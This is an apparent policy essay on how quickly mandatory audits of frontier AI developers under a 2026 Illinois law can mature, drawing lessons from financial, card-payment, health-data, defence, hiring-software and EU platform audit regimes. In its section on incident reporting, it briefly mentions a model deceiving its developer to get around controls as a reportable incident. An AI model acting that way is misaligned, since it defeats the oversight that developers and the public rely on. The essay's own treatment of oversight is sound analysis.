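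They are right that standards are missing, as the table shows. The Chamber's warning is also plausible, since customers may take a state registration number as a sign of quality despite the printed disclaimer. NetChoice's objection is a little weaker than it sounds, because much of the Illinois audit involves checking whether a company kept its own promises, many of which a competent auditor can check without an industry standard. The auditor would most need a standard to decide whether a test was good enough or a deviation was "material".

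Supporters reply that the alternative is worse. According to AnIntent, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework". Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". McNerney argued for SB 813 by saying that the federal government was unable or unwilling to assess AI's risks.

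These are good reasons for wanting outside checks, but they don't show that the checks will be good by 2028. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, told the California hearing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison also supports the Chamber's case, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to work from.

The coalition that opposed New York's original bill also worried that audits would keep smaller developers out. The Illinois act largely avoids this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit. The remaining companies can afford an auditor, so cost is a much weaker objection than it was for the machine shops under CMMC.

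Waiting to require audits might not produce standards either. California's abandoned plan would have given auditors until 2030 but didn't ask anyone to write criteria in the meantime. Illinois also doesn't ask anyone to write criteria, but it requires each audit report to describe the auditor's methodology. If that description is still readable after redaction, outsiders will be able to compare how auditors approached the same job and argue about which method should become the standard.

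## What the timelines suggest for frontier AI

Illinois allows just under 18 months between the governor's signature on 6 July 2026 and the start of the audit requirement on 1 January 2028. Section 404 was the fastest of the mandates in this history. Its overseer took 19 months just to write the audit standard, even with a licensed profession and an existing control framework to build on.

### Applying the older intervals

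The table below moves each older regime's starting date to July 2026. The starting date is when the duty was adopted, except for HIPAA, where it is Congress's 2009 order to audit. "After" means the regime had still not reached the milestone by December 2026, so the date shown is the earliest possible.

| Pace | Criteria and method | Qualified auditors | Routine audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 | Early 2028 | Already licensed | 2029 |
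| PCI DSS, largest US merchants | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 or 2034 |
| HIPAA | Late 2029 | After early 2044 | After early 2044 |
| CMMC Level 2 | Already existed | 2030 | After mid-2032 |
| California cybersecurity audits | 2031, criteria only | No accreditation | After mid-2032 |
| GDPR certification | Early 2033 | Early 2033 | After early 2037 |

On 1 January 2028, the frontier AI duty will be both adopted and binding, which are two of the seven milestones. If a common audit method followed as quickly as it did under section 404, it would arrive some weeks later. At the pace of most other regimes, it would arrive between 2029 and 2033.

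A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter, since the first Illinois reports may not appear until late 2028. But section 404's pace is probably too optimistic a guide for Illinois, because Congress had created a body to write that standard and Illinois has not given the job to anyone. Auditors can still start without a common method, as some did for Visa, but the first AI audits will probably vary at least as much as those early card audits.

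### Why AI auditing could mature faster

The small number of companies is the best reason to expect faster progress. Illinois is likely to cover about five developers at first, whereas Visa's 2007 figures covered 326 of the largest merchants and CMMC may cover 76,000 firms. If each AI audit kept 20 specialists busy for three months, five audits a year would take 25 person-years of work, which a single small firm could supply. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report on US security regimes from nuclear plants to payment cards, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also expect the small number of developers to allow closer contact and more tailored oversight.

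Some developers may also resist less than merchants and defence contractors did. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part in the technology industry's fierce lobbying in Illinois. Developers already let outsiders test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems in such tests and that the developers then fixed them.

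AI auditors can also borrow from older professions. Accountants and ISO certifiers know how to sample records, document evidence and handle conflicts of interest, but they would need help judging whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was sound. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without all the necessary skills subcontract or form consortia.

AI could do some of the audit work. Instead of testing a sample of 25 records, an auditor could have a model read all of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see. But automation also made it easier for SOC 2 firms to sell near-identical reports. The strongest models also come from the companies under audit, so an auditor might have to either check a developer with that developer's own model or give a competitor's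 model access to the developer's secrets.

### Why it could take longer

There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so an auditor has no simple check for whether a model could help someone kill more than 50 people. Mitch and colleagues found that developers who publish security frameworks differ in how they assess capabilities, which thresholds they set and which controls they plan. The RAND researchers sketch a regime for high-risk models that sorts developers by training computation, with the top tier above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. Computation is fairly easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

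Models also change faster than people write standards. A new security standard for the US electric grid can take two to four years to come into force. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to work with images. In early 2023 outside programmers built AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. OpenAI's evaluations of the model had not suggested that this would happen. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance if its users get better biological design software.

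Brundage and colleagues would address this by auditing different things on different schedules. Auditors would conduct in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, reassess a company after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. They would specify the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. An annual audit of the kind Illinois requires suits only the slow-moving matters. Verizon's interim assessments showed that PCI DSS had this problem with much simpler systems.

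Secrecy will make it harder for auditors to learn from each other. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outsiders non-public information under one-off contracts, and can influence what the outsiders test and publish. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, so the problem of access to developers can be solved. Checking the auditors is harder, because nobody can cheaply set up a fake frontier developer the way Rahaman and colleagues set up a fake shop with planted faults to test PCI scanners. The Illinois General Assembly's act also exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them.

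Experts are scarce, even though auditing might need only a few dozen of them. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or recently did. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between the industry and audit firms, which would protect auditors' independence but temporarily worsen the shortage.

The date could also move. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Audit firms that remember CMMC may wait to see whether the Illinois duty survives before hiring.

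### Learning from disasters

Security standards often improved after something went wrong. Mitch and colleagues recount that in 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry then set up a body to run voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. An even larger blackout followed in 2003, and in 2005, four decades after the first, Congress passed a law that made the standards enforceable.

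People also learned from smaller failures. After a breach, Verizon's investigators could compare the security measures a company lacked with those its assessor had approved. AI developers may have fewer such chances to learn, because their audits are supposed to prevent incidents that kill dozens of people. Brundage and colleagues argue that avoiding the worst AI risks therefore requires more foresight than other industries showed.

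Near misses could provide some of the same evidence, but Illinois doesn't require developers to report many of them. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm. For example, the state's reporting rule covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

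Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. Mitch and colleagues describe the US security programme for chemical plants as a preventive measure, taken partly because more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a plant. The homeland security department then went more than a decade without updating the programme's cybersecurity guidance, and Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023. This is only one case, but it suggests that preventive rules may be harder to keep current when no accident keeps attention on them.

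The usual cycle of failure and revision may also be too slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues write that many experts expect frontier systems to outperform people at most tasks in the coming years. If those experts are right, standards writers may have only a few rounds of yearly audits to learn from before their methods become inadequate for the systems.

### Audits of hiring software in New York City

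New York City provides the closest direct evidence on compulsory AI audits. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor compare how the tools treat applicants of different races and sexes each year, and must publish the results.

The city allowed about as much time as Illinois. It enacted the law in late 2021, and its consumer and worker protection department wrote the detailed rules. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a first version in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the text in December and held another hearing in January. It published the final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing them on 5 July, after two postponements.

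Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its software is covered. The law applies if the employer relies only on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

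For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for public audits up to early November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools. The city had no central collection of reports, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to compare years.

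Missing data often made it hard to judge bias from the audits. The city's rules define an impact ratio as one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, giving a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected five of them. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 47 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could have ratios below 0.8 after accounting for missing data like this.

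Employers had weak reasons to do better. The department relied on complaints, and *Null Compliance* identified none. An employer that posted a bad result might also provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The law set no limit on how biased a tool could be.

Illinois's law avoids some of these problems. It defines the companies it covers by computation and revenue, so developers have much less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them. It also requires developers to send redacted reports to the state, and five companies' reports will be easy to find. But Illinois doesn't give auditors a common calculation, as New York City did, and neither law specifies how safe or fair a system must be.

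### Audits of large online platforms in Europe

The EU's audits of online platforms are more encouraging on speed. The Digital Services Act came into force in November 2022 and requires the largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission named the first 19 in April 2023 and adopted rules for the audits that October. The first reports came out in late November 2024, two years after the law took effect. Large accounting firms did much of the work, and auditors found that some platforms had not met all their duties.

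At that pace, Illinois would have its first reports in the summer of 2028. Both cases involve a few rich companies that can hire existing audit firms. However, the Commission wrote rules for the audits, supervises the platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Some of the platforms' duties are also easy to check, such as giving users a way to report illegal content. Auditing how platforms assess "systemic risks" to society is closer to what AI auditors will face, and the quality of that work matters more than its speed.

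### Who should write the standards and do the audits

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, including aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It scored each industry on factors such as how severe and uncertain its risks are, how costly its claims are to verify and how sensitive its information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market.

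On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that government staff take part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. Their study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure whether the division works, and nine cases are too few to show that. The recommendation does make sense for sensitive information, since a government tester may have the security clearance to see files that a developer would not show an accounting firm.

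Public testing also needs a steady budget. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. If 200 staff each cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $40 million a year, more than four times the total value of HHS's contract with KPMG for the HIPAA pilot. A national government could easily afford that, but HHS couldn't get the money for a permanent audit programme.

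Brundage and colleagues would let private firms audit, overseen by an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the PCAOB. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The paper also proposes accreditation with several tiers and specialist endorsements, and standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, but the proposal would also expose them to inspection. SOC 2 supports the idea fairly well, because it had trouble with copied reports despite licensed auditors and peer review.

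Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards for AI are harmful because inconsistent standards multiply and soon go out of date. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the methods, and audits that cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as the finished model. The closest equivalent among the older regimes is the PCI Security Standards Council, which has revised its standard far more often than most. Yet even the Council allowed three years between publishing version 4.0 and enforcing all of it, so an AI board would need a way to make small changes quickly. The claim that fixed standards do harm seems too strong, since basic lists of requirements helped the weakest hospitals and utilities, even when experts found the lists crude.

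Mitch and colleagues concluded that security regimes work less well when they lack a capable overseer, clear requirements, independent checks or enforcement. Companies that only attested to their own compliance often fell short, as audits of defence contractors showed in 2019. Illinois has arranged independent checks but has no overseer for the auditors and only modest penalties. In the RAND researchers' illustrative regime, the worst violations would carry a penalty of at least $10 million, plus more for each day they continued, whereas Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million. The researchers couldn't establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because too little data is public. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers.

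### Three ways to time a mandate

Lawmakers could let voluntary audits develop before making them mandatory. ISO 27001 is the best example in favor of this approach, because the standard and its certifiers were ready when Germany required grid operators to get certified. Voluntary testing would also let AI auditors try out methods without a legal penalty for every mistake. But the British specification behind ISO 27001 took years to write, and GDPR certification shows that companies may not volunteer even when a scheme is ready. Brundage and colleagues add that voluntary audits disadvantage careful developers, who pay for scrutiny that others avoid.

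A second approach is to announce dates in advance and phase the duty in. Visa's deadlines worked once it attached fines and lower fees to them, and the EU's platform audits arrived on time. The risk is that someone moves the date, as the Pentagon did. Phasing in by company size would do little for frontier AI because so few companies qualify, but lawmakers could phase in the depth of the audit. First-year audits might check only whether a developer kept its promises, and later audits could also judge whether its tests were good enough. The New York bill introduced in May 2026 would instead phase in the accreditation of auditors.

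Lawmakers could also impose the duty first and correct it later, which is roughly what Illinois has done. Section 404 shows that this can work when the same body inspects the audits and can rewrite the rules, as the PCAOB did when it replaced its first standard. New York City also imposed its duty quickly, but its department didn't collect the audits, so it had little evidence for improving them.

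For frontier AI, the third approach has the advantage of producing evidence early, since a standard-writer would learn more from five uneven audit reports than from another round of proposals. It needs someone to read the reports and act on them. The Illinois act gives a small part of this job to the state's emergency management agency, which must report to legislators by 1 January 2029 and every year after, including any changes it recommends to the act. Developers have until the end of 2028 to hire their first auditor and 30 days to publish each report after receiving it, so the agency may have few audits to draw on before its second report, due in January 2030.
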